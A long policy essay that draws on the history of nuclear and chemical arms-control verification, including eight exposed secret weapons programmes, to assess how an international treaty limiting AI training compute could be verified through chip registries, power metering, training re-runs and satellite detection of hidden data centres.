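A century of arms control treaties is a better guide than chip smuggling to how states behave under limits they have accepted, because China never agreed to the American chip controls. Inspectors have been good at checking the weapons and materials that governments declare but poor at finding hidden ones. Spies, defectors or a lost war exposed most of the known secret programmes, often after many years. Even so, far fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than could have, and treaties are probably part of the reason.

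### How inspectors check

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. Each plant's operator records how much uranium or plutonium arrives and leaves. Inspectors compare these records with what is there by counting containers, weighing some of them and sending samples to a laboratory. Cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

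The IAEA judges missing material against roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the type that explodes. An auditor would notice a gap of that size in a small store, but measurement error can hide it in a big plant. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1% error would be 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors at such plants depend heavily on cameras and sensors as well as the accounts.

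The United States and the Soviet Union at first relied on satellites to detect cheating. In the SALT I agreements of 1972, they froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide launchers from them. Similar talks had failed in 1964. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the difference to better satellites, which let each side count the other's missile silos without entering the country. In 1983, American satellites also spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, where one of the 1972 agreements prohibited it. The Soviet government admitted the violation six years later and took the radar down.

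Satellites could not keep track of smaller missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, therefore needed inspectors on the ground. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of 2,692 missiles. Each side also stationed inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years.

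New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. They exchanged detailed data twice a year, and each could make 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors picked a missile and their hosts opened its nose, so the inspectors could count the covered warheads without learning their design. The two countries completed 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in 2020. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, recounts that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

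The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, contains the strongest inspection right on paper. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, and the accused government cannot refuse, although it may cover equipment to protect unrelated secrets. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No member used this right in the convention's first 28 years, not even Britain after it blamed Russia for a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. An accuser has to name the right building, and a search that found nothing would help a guilty government look innocent.

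### Eight secret programmes

The table lists eight breaches by states that had joined the treaty in question. Most of the starting dates are approximate.

| Programme | Breach began | Exposed | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ weapons | 1975 | 1989 | A defector |
| Iraq, nuclear | Early 1980s | 1991 | Inspections after a lost war |
| Iran, uranium enrichment | Mid-1980s | 2002 | An exile group |
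| North Korea, plutonium | 1989 | 1992 | Laboratory tests on inspectors' samples |
| North Korea, uranium enrichment | Late 1990s | 2002 | American intelligence |
| Libya, uranium enrichment | 1997 | 2003 | Intelligence and a seized cargo |
| Syria, reactor | 2001 | 2007 | Photographs obtained by Israel |
| Russia, banned missile | 2008 | 2014 | American intelligence on flight tests |

Ordinary inspections exposed only one of the eight programmes. Even the quickest discovery took about three years, and the list leaves out any that nobody has found.

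**The Soviet Union.** The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government hid much of its biological weapons programme inside Biopreparat, an organisation with tens of thousands of staff that officially developed vaccines and other medical products. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found the story plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it existed and promised to end it. American and British experts then visited several civilian sites, but Russia never let them into its military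 biological laboratories.

**Iraq.** During the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear site, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and found the declared material in place. They saw only the buildings that held it, while Iraq worked on enriching uranium in other buildings nearby and in plants elsewhere. After Iraq's defeat in 1991 the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they found the enrichment equipment and documents. Iraq still hid most of its germ-weapons programme for several more years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

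The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. It lets inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice and swab surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. More than 140 states have accepted it, but it is voluntary, so a government planning to cheat can refuse it.

**North Korea.** Inspectors detected North Korea's cheating quickly, but this did not stop its weapons programme. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium on at least three occasions. The IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, and North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. By then North Korea may have had enough plutonium for a bomb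 or two. In 2002 the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium as well. The deal collapsed, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT and openly built nuclear weapons.

**Libya and Syria.** Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s. After helping to build Pakistan's bomb, he sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through companies in Dubai, Malaysia and elsewhere. Pakistan never joined the NPT, so the cheating parties were supplied from outside the treaty. In October 2003, American and British officials had a ship diverted to Italy and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya was already holding secret talks with both governments, and that December it gave up its programme and let them remove the equipment. Khan confessed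 on television, and Pakistan's president pardoned him.

Syria built a reactor in the desert with North Korean help and disguised it as an ordinary building. Israel bombed it in September 2007, and Syria cleared away the ruins. The IAEA was allowed one visit and found traces of uranium. In 2011 it concluded that the building was very likely a reactor, but the Security Council took no action.

The INF Treaty let the United States and Russia test ship-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land. According to the US director of national intelligence, Russia tested a new missile to well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then to less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so only American intelligence could catch this. The United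 States publicly accused Russia in 2014, and Russia denied it, putting the missile's range at 480 km. In August 2019 the United States left the treaty, which freed Russia to build such missiles openly.

### Iran since 2002

An Iranian exile group revealed a hidden enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and the IAEA later found that Iran had concealed enrichment work for 18 years. Years of sanctions led to a 2015 deal under which Iran cut its enrichment and accepted unusually close monitoring. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping within the limits. President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the 90% or so that bomb designers prefer.

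On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel attacked first, and the United States joined later that month. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that inspectors still don't know exactly where the plant is. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began. That stockpile contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the amount the IAEA uses as its benchmark for one bomb.

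Nobody outside Iran has verified what happened to this uranium. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that Iran has refused access to the bombed sites since the attacks, and that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the United States and Israel struck nuclear sites again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. It quotes Iran's deputy foreign minister as saying that inspectors cannot return to the damaged sites until the war ends for good and Iran's conditions are met.

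EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, calls Iran the only NPT member without nuclear weapons to have produced so much highly enriched uranium, and sees no credible civilian reason for it. But Libnanews points out that an inability to verify the stock does not prove that Iran has diverted it to weapons. The strikes on Iran badly damaged its known nuclear plants, but also ended the monitoring that had tracked the uranium. A government that bombs a suspected violator may therefore know less about it afterwards.

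### Disarmament that inspectors confirmed

South Africa built six nuclear bombs outside the NPT and had begun a seventh. Its government dismantled them, joined the treaty in 1991 and revealed the programme in 1993. Inspectors then had to check that it had kept nothing back. They went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant, worked out how much highly enriched uranium it should have produced, and compared this with the stock they could measure. They found no sign that any was missing. South Africa helped by letting them visit almost any site they asked to see, including former weapons buildings.

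This is the best evidence that a state can prove it has disarmed, but it also shows that such proof depends heavily on the state wanting to provide it. Iraq had ended its programmes by 1996, according to Coe and Vaynman, but it obstructed inspections and could not convince the United States that they were over.

The chemical convention has also been most successful at destroying what states declared. Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and international inspectors confirmed the destruction of all of it. The United States finished last, in July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline. The delay came from the cost and danger of burning or neutralising old munitions near American towns, and inspectors could follow the work throughout.

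Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention could confirm only the destruction of weapons they knew about. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017, months before the Salisbury nerve agent attack. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In 2017 its air force used sarin again. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the inspectors' organisation estimated that more than 100 sites might have belonged to the chemical weapons programme, far more than Assad had declared.

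### What the statistics show

Individual cases can mislead, because secret programmes attract more news coverage than countries that keep their promises. For a more general answer, Steven Hoffman and colleagues in 2022 collected every quantitative study they could find on the effects of treaties among three or more countries. They found 224 studies and pooled the results of the 82 of higher quality. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what they were meant to. Treaties on security, human rights, the environment, humanitarian crises and the sea had no measurable effect overall.

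Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design feature linked to better results. Provisions for complaints, oversight or transparency made no measurable difference. This fits the condition for deterrence, p × F > G, because catching violators does little to deter them if no penalty follows. Another possible explanation is that governments insist on oversight where they most expect cheating, which would make oversight look useless even if it helped.

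The study provides less evidence about arms control than its title suggests. It excluded treaties between two countries, such as SALT I, the INF Treaty and New START. Its result on enforcement also combines security treaties with four other kinds, and measures that help enforce a fisheries treaty may not work for one that limits missiles.

Research on the NPT itself is more encouraging but harder to interpret. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 earlier studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant link. Governments choose whether to join, so if those with no interest in the bomb are the quickest to sign, members will mostly comply even if the treaty has no effect.

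Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then compared members with similar non-members. The estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far. But a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to act like one that doesn't, and researchers can't fully correct for that with any data set. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding.

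CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* adds that only North Korea has left the treaty, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under both the treaty and its inspections. North Korea separated its first plutonium after joining the treaty but before admitting inspectors.

Sanctions may explain some of this restraint. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) studied countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, along with a new data set of American sanctions against nuclear programmes. Since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible by writing sanctions into law, the threat has deterred countries from starting programmes, but sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way. Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb. Eight depend on American trade and protection, so they drop the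 idea. The other two are isolated, so they go ahead and ignore the sanctions that follow. All the sanctions imposed have failed, even though the threat of them deterred eight of the ten governments.

Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so in the following decades, according to Nicholas Miller of Brown University. That timing is consistent with the threat of punishment deterring governments, though the NPT also gained members over the same period and the Cold War ended. According to a commentary by CNAS (2019), the threat has helped but is becoming less effective, because Washington has kept punishing Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea even after they took steps to limit their programmes. The threat gives a government no reason to comply if it expects to be punished either way. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his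 centrifuges in 2003, and eight years later NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow and kill him.

### Easy promises and hard ones

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American legal scholars, argued in 1993 that states keep most of their treaty obligations most of the time, and that lapses usually come from vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time it takes to change. They therefore thought clearer rules, practical help and discussion would do more good than punishment.

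George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that states comply with treaties because they mostly sign ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. If so, a high rate of compliance shows only that the promises were easy to keep. When a treaty demands larger sacrifices, states gain more by cheating, and it takes a harsher punishment to deter them.

SALT I supports the argument of Downs and colleagues. It froze the number of launchers but not the number of warheads, so each side kept to the limit and fitted several warheads to each missile. The INF Treaty is harder to reconcile with their argument, because it abolished a whole class of weapons and both sides apparently kept to it for about two decades.

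The eight secret programmes count against Chayes and Chayes, since none came from a misunderstanding or a lack of skill. But the nuclear cases involve five of the NPT's roughly 190 members. Clear rules and practical help may be enough to get most governments to comply, but not the few that badly want a weapon. A treaty that stopped frontier developers from training larger models would be hard to keep, especially for a state trying to catch up.

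### Transparency and military secrets

States rarely sign arms control treaties, even when both sides would gain from a limit and inspectors could check it. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating can often see other secrets too, such as where a base is vulnerable or how few weapons the state has. A state may then refuse inspection even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

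Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving aside the discount that states apply to future benefits, the first state keeps the agreement when

[λ + (1 − λ) × τ] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, which the cheater loses if it is caught or once its new weapons become known. G is the cheater's gain from having the weapons rather than being caught, and k is the cost of the attempt.

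Suppose G is 100, k is 1 and S is 20. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success in each period, inspectors need to detect at least 39% of attempts to deter cheating. If the state has better engineers and the chance of success is 20%, inspectors need to detect 94%. Suppose also that any inspection able to detect more than 60% would show the enemy where to attack. An agreement is then possible in the first case but not the second, even though both states would be better off with one.

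In the 1990s, weapons inspections in Iraq posed a danger to Saddam Hussein's regime. Inspectors wanted to search his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams, and the United States was supporting plots to overthrow him. He and his officials discuss the danger from inspections in recordings captured after the 2003 invasion. American leaders mostly took his resistance as proof that he had weapons.

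Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war in 2003. That is probably too confident, because the United States also wanted Saddam gone for other reasons. As evidence that inspectors could have determined whether Iraq had banned weapons, they cite the Iraq Survey Group, which found no stockpiles. But that group worked under American occupation, when no Iraqi government could refuse it access.

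Between the world wars, the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which might have led France to doubt British promises of help against Germany. The great powers agreed to limit large warships, because spies and newspapers could follow the building of a battleship for years. They reached no agreement on aircraft or armies. Factories could switch from making civilian aircraft to making bombers, and only intrusive inspection could have shown that they had not.

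Although France and Britain thought that the inspections imposed by the Treaty of Versailles had worked, Germany trained fighter pilots from 1925 at Lipetsk, in the Soviet Union, where Allied inspectors could not go. Chinese developers use the same kind of gap when they train models in foreign data centres.

The INF negotiators found a way to ease the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own most secret factories, and the final treaty allowed less. A sensor at the gate of the Soviet factory showed whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Negotiators accepted that this would miss some violations because it would still deter most of them. The 2015 Iran deal was a similar compromise, with close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but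 not of the military bases where engineers might test explosives for a bomb.

A neutral inspector could also help by reporting only whether a state had kept the rules. Both sides would have to trust that the inspectors were impartial and that neither side's spies could join the team. The CIA's use of the Iraq inspections to spy has made that trust harder to earn.

### Civilian twins

Most weapons are related to civilian technologies, and Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which of these weapons make arms control difficult. They classify 24 weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look reveals more secrets when the technology is widely used.

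| | Few uses | Used widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspection or none |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right the "dead zone". Their scores depend on case studies and judgement, and other causes of failure, such as a government's wish to stay ahead, may overlap with these two. But the pattern helps explain why nuclear inspections are possible. Nuclear plants have few other uses, so opening them to foreign inspectors reveals little about the rest of a country's military or economy.

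AI models clearly belong in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe judge how recognisable a weapon is by its physical features, how engineers develop it, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast someone could convert the civilian version. A general-purpose model that finds software flaws for a bank can also find them for an army. The military version has no distinctive physical features, comes from the same training as the civilian one, and can run in the same building. Converting the model may take only new instructions.

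Treaty writers can avoid part of this problem by limiting civilian and military uses alike. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles. Spies could have checked such a ban without having to tell tractors from tanks, but losing civilian vehicles would have done far too much harm. A cap on training compute similarly applies to all uses, so inspectors need to check only the size of a training run, not the model's purpose. But the cap also stops large models meant for medicine or science, so it is less harmful than a vehicle ban only if people can do without those models.

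### AI compared with nuclear weapons

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a 2023 case study, finds that AI inspectors, like nuclear inspectors, would probably have to check companies as well as governments, protect sensitive information, and account for a whole country's stock of dual-use items against skilled opponents. It also predicts that governments would bear less cost for inspecting AI than for inspecting nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a low priority at the time. The table shows the main physical differences between the two fields.

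| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck material | About 25 kg of uranium-235 or 8 kg of plutonium for a first bomb | Advanced AI chips: 80 to 80,000 H100s for a year, depending on the limit |
| Number of sites | More than 1,300 under IAEA safeguards; about a dozen countries enrich uranium | A small number of giant data centres for the largest models; a single room under the strictest limit |
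| Civilian use | Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3–5%; bombs usually need about 90% | The same chips, and often the same models, serve both |
| Ease of copying | Every bomb needs new material | Anyone who has a finished model can copy it |
| Speed | Usually years | Weeks or months for a training run |

Nuclear weapons and advanced AI both depend on something scarce that few factories can make. Scher and colleagues think this makes an AI treaty verifiable, but warn that the bottleneck could loosen the longer governments wait. Chips have serial numbers, which makes them easier to count than plutonium in a pipe, and a hidden stock of chips becomes outdated, while plutonium lasts for thousands of years. But the IAEA has decades of accounts for nuclear material, and nobody has kept comparable records for chips. If factories had made 20 million H100-equivalents and inspectors could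 account for 99% of them, the missing 200,000 would be 2,500 times the 80 chips that can reach the strictest proposed limit in a year.

**Sites and civilian use.** A uranium enrichment plant has one main product, and a sample shows how far the operator has enriched it. Particles left at the site can reveal secret enrichment years later. By contrast, a data centre may serve thousands of customers, and a finished calculation leaves no residue in the building. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification uses physical measurements that independent experts can check, but nobody has a comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it appears.

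A large civilian industry can also help inspectors. Miller (2017) argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that nuclear power gives a country the skills to build a bomb but also makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more costly. A civilian AI industry might have the same effect in a country whose economy relied on imported chips, but not in one that made its own.

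Inspectors could confirm South Africa's nuclear disarmament because uranium can be in only one place at a time, but an AI model can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a 10-gigabit connection in under 15 minutes. A developer could delete a forbidden model in front of inspectors, and no accounting method could show that it hadn't kept a copy elsewhere. A treaty can therefore restrict the making of new models much more reliably than it can remove existing ones.

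The IAEA aims to detect within a month any diversion of uranium or plutonium that is nearly ready for use in a bomb. A similar schedule would be too slow for AI, because even the chips from the Hao Global smuggling case could start and finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP between two monthly visits. Delays like those in detecting the eight secret programmes, which ranged from three to 17 years, would be far worse, because a cheating party could train several generations of models in that time. Constant monitoring, like that at the gates of the INF missile factories, could detect cheating quickly enough at declared data centres, but not at data centres that inspectors did not know existed.

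## Could a hidden AI project be found?

Foreign governments would probably notice a secret data centre big enough to train a leading model within a few months. They would probably miss 100 chips in an ordinary building, though that many could exceed the strictest proposed compute limit in less than a year. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing such a limit into three tasks: monitoring chips inspectors already know about, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden ones.

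Doing two of these well is not enough. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared data centres but only 30% at hidden ones. A sensible cheat would use a hidden one, so the overall chance of detection is about 30%. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 18 interviews with experts, is the source of this weakest-link rule.

### Watching known chips

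Scher and Thiergart (2024) concede in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the best technical tools do not exist yet, but argue that physical access can often replace them. Inspectors could visit a data centre, count its chips, check them for tampering and install cameras. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of their work, governments could begin this almost immediately. Inspectors could also question staff. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares evading inspectors to taking off in a plane without the air-traffic controller noticing.

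All this requires the host country's consent. A draft US rule from February 2026 would have required foreign buyers of larger chip orders to admit US inspectors, but the Commerce Department withdrew it within weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

Most proposed agreements would let people keep running existing models, which engineers call inference, so inspectors need a way to tell inference from training. They cannot do this by looking at the chips. During training, all the chips calculate at once and then must share their results before the next step can begin, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. This produces heavy traffic between chips and a regular rhythm in their power use, which inspectors could look for. Inspectors could also cap the speed of the connections between chips, which would slow a large training run far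 more than it would slow answers to users. Baker and colleagues treat power and traffic patterns only as supporting evidence, because these patterns are too coarse to distinguish permitted training from forbidden training.

Inspectors can check what a developer reports about a training run by re-running parts of it. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed such a scheme in 2023. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the code and data used between copies. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, start from the earlier copy, and see whether the same code and data produce the later one. They do this on chips they trust, at a site where the developer can control what information leaves.

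If a developer lied about 50 of a run's 1,000 intervals and inspectors repeated 60 at random, they would have about a 95% chance of catching the lie (roughly 1 − 0.95^60) while repeating only 6% of the work. In practice the check is less certain. AI chips don't produce exactly the same numbers each time, so inspectors must accept near matches, and Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fabricate records that pass.

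**Power meters.** Re-running part of a declared job does not show what else the chips did, so inspectors also need to account for the site's total computing. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and its declared work should take 20 days, but power meters show the chips were busy for 30. The ten unexplained days amount to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the strictest treaty limit.

Such estimates have a margin of error, as does accounting for nuclear material at large plants. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a 1% error could hide the work of 1,000 chips, which can perform 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. Baker and colleagues therefore think outside measurements suit agreements that can tolerate some undeclared computing, unlike the strictest treaty.

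**Network taps.** Devices on the cables could record a random sample of the data that chips exchange, and inspectors could compare it with the work the developer declared. Capturing all the traffic would require manufacturers to redesign hardware that they now package with the chips. The taps would also reveal little if the data were encrypted and the developer kept the key. Each government would worry that the other's devices were spying, so Baker and colleagues suggest simple devices with published designs, which both sides could take apart.

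**Controls on the chip.** Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved software, and that software could make the chip sign a record of every job it runs. Confidential Computing could let inspectors test a secret model and learn only whether it passed. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic. A more ambitious option is a chip that would run only licensed jobs.

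These controls would give the clearest view of what a chip does, but today's chips are not secure enough to rely on against a government. Intel reported that researchers found 55 flaws in its own and AMD's versions of such features in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw once a chip has left the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

**Staff.** A large AI project involves many people who might reveal it. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's first Gemini paper lists more than 1,200. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be about 95%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. Real employees don't decide independently, and a state that chose loyal staff and watched them closely would make each of them less likely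 to report it.

The table compares the state of these tools.

| Method | What it can show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips a site has, and whether anyone has tampered with them | Usable almost at once, if the host agrees |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Any kind of breach | Usable now, but with uncertain results |
| Power meters | Computing missing from a declaration | Analysts still need better ways to interpret the readings |
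| Re-running training | Whether a declared run happened as described | Needs trusted sites and better tests for faked records |
| Network taps | Whether traffic fits the declared work | Needs new devices, and redesigned hardware for full coverage |
| On-chip controls | Exactly what a chip ran | Basic versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |

If doubts remain, inspectors can have a site switched off and check that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten think this last resort makes it possible in principle to monitor known chips, even under a low limit. It would be expensive, since 100,000 idle H100s are about $3 billion of equipment. Better tools would let more sites keep running. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want governments to speed up work on verification now. They are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, but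 think the tools are worth having in case governments decide to try.

### Tracking new chips

Counting new chips should be easier, because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. One of these machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, three academics write in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, and its mirrors come from one German company, Zeiss.

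A registry would give each chip an identity at the factory and record every later owner and location until it was destroyed. Inspectors would then check a random sample. If the registry lists 1 million chips and 10,000 are missing, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 100 are missing, inspectors need about 30,000 checks for the same confidence. A registry therefore still works under a limit so strict that even 100 missing chips matter, but auditing it costs far more.

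Chips could reduce the number of visits by reporting roughly where they are. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if a server sends a chip a message and gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 km away. That is precise enough to tell Texas from China. But MIRI warns that current chips don't protect their secret keys well enough to stop a capable government from faking the reply.

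If tracking failed, members could halt chip production altogether. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today and for the next few years. It would become more practical if older, simpler chips were enough to break the limit, but even then the factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI*, a commentary on the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, recommends stricter limits on selling factory equipment than on selling chips. This is because AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a country that built up chip factories as a member and then left could go on making chips for much longer.

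The hardest part may be checking China's own factories, where foreign inspectors would see technology that Beijing has spent years developing under American sanctions. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether the tools could work, not the legal and commercial obstacles or how Washington and Beijing would check each other's domestic enforcement.

### Finding hidden chips

A registry that starts now does not cover the chips people already own. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are counted as China's and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. They expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million. Some of those were probably smuggled.

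Knowing who owns a chip is also different from knowing where it is. Epoch AI has identified data centres holding only 15% of the total, although it looked only for very large ones. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, is optimistic about completing the list. He points out that companies record expensive equipment when they buy it and again when they claim tax relief on it. These records would help to find a company's chips, but they would be less useful for finding a secret government project, because a government controls its own tax office.

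Satellites can find large AI computing sites by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts of power and needs cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, yet it fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres. Such a small building with so much cooling stands out, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit inside a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

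The figure of 10 megawatts is based on a single analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten admit. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to show where detection fails, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller ones. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

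Electricity records could narrow the search, because data centres use a lot of power day and night. A 2023 estimate puts the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Twenty teams each inspecting one site a day could visit 1,325 in about ten weeks, but would need four years for 30,000. These figures leave out other buildings with similar power demand. The United States alone has millions of business electricity customers, among which a site with 100 H100s would not stand out. A hostile government could also refuse to share the records.

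Other sensors are more useful for checking a suspected site than for finding one. Seismic instruments, for example, might detect vibration from underground cooling machinery, but someone would first have to place them near the right site.

### From hidden chips to a forbidden model

A hidden site matters more the faster it could train a forbidden model. At 40% of capacity, 10,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second, so they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days. The table gives the times for other sizes, up to the 10^27 FLOP limit in the loosest proposals.

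| H100s | Power (megawatts) | Visibility from space if nobody hides the site | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | High | 7 hours | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 10 | Mostly visible | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 | Resembles many ordinary buildings | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 | No distinctive sign | 290 days | 790 years |

Satellites could therefore help a lot in enforcing a limit of 10^27 FLOP, because a site small enough to escape notice would take longer to reach that limit than its chips are likely to last. They could not enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because a container of chips could pass it before anyone had a reason to look for the container.

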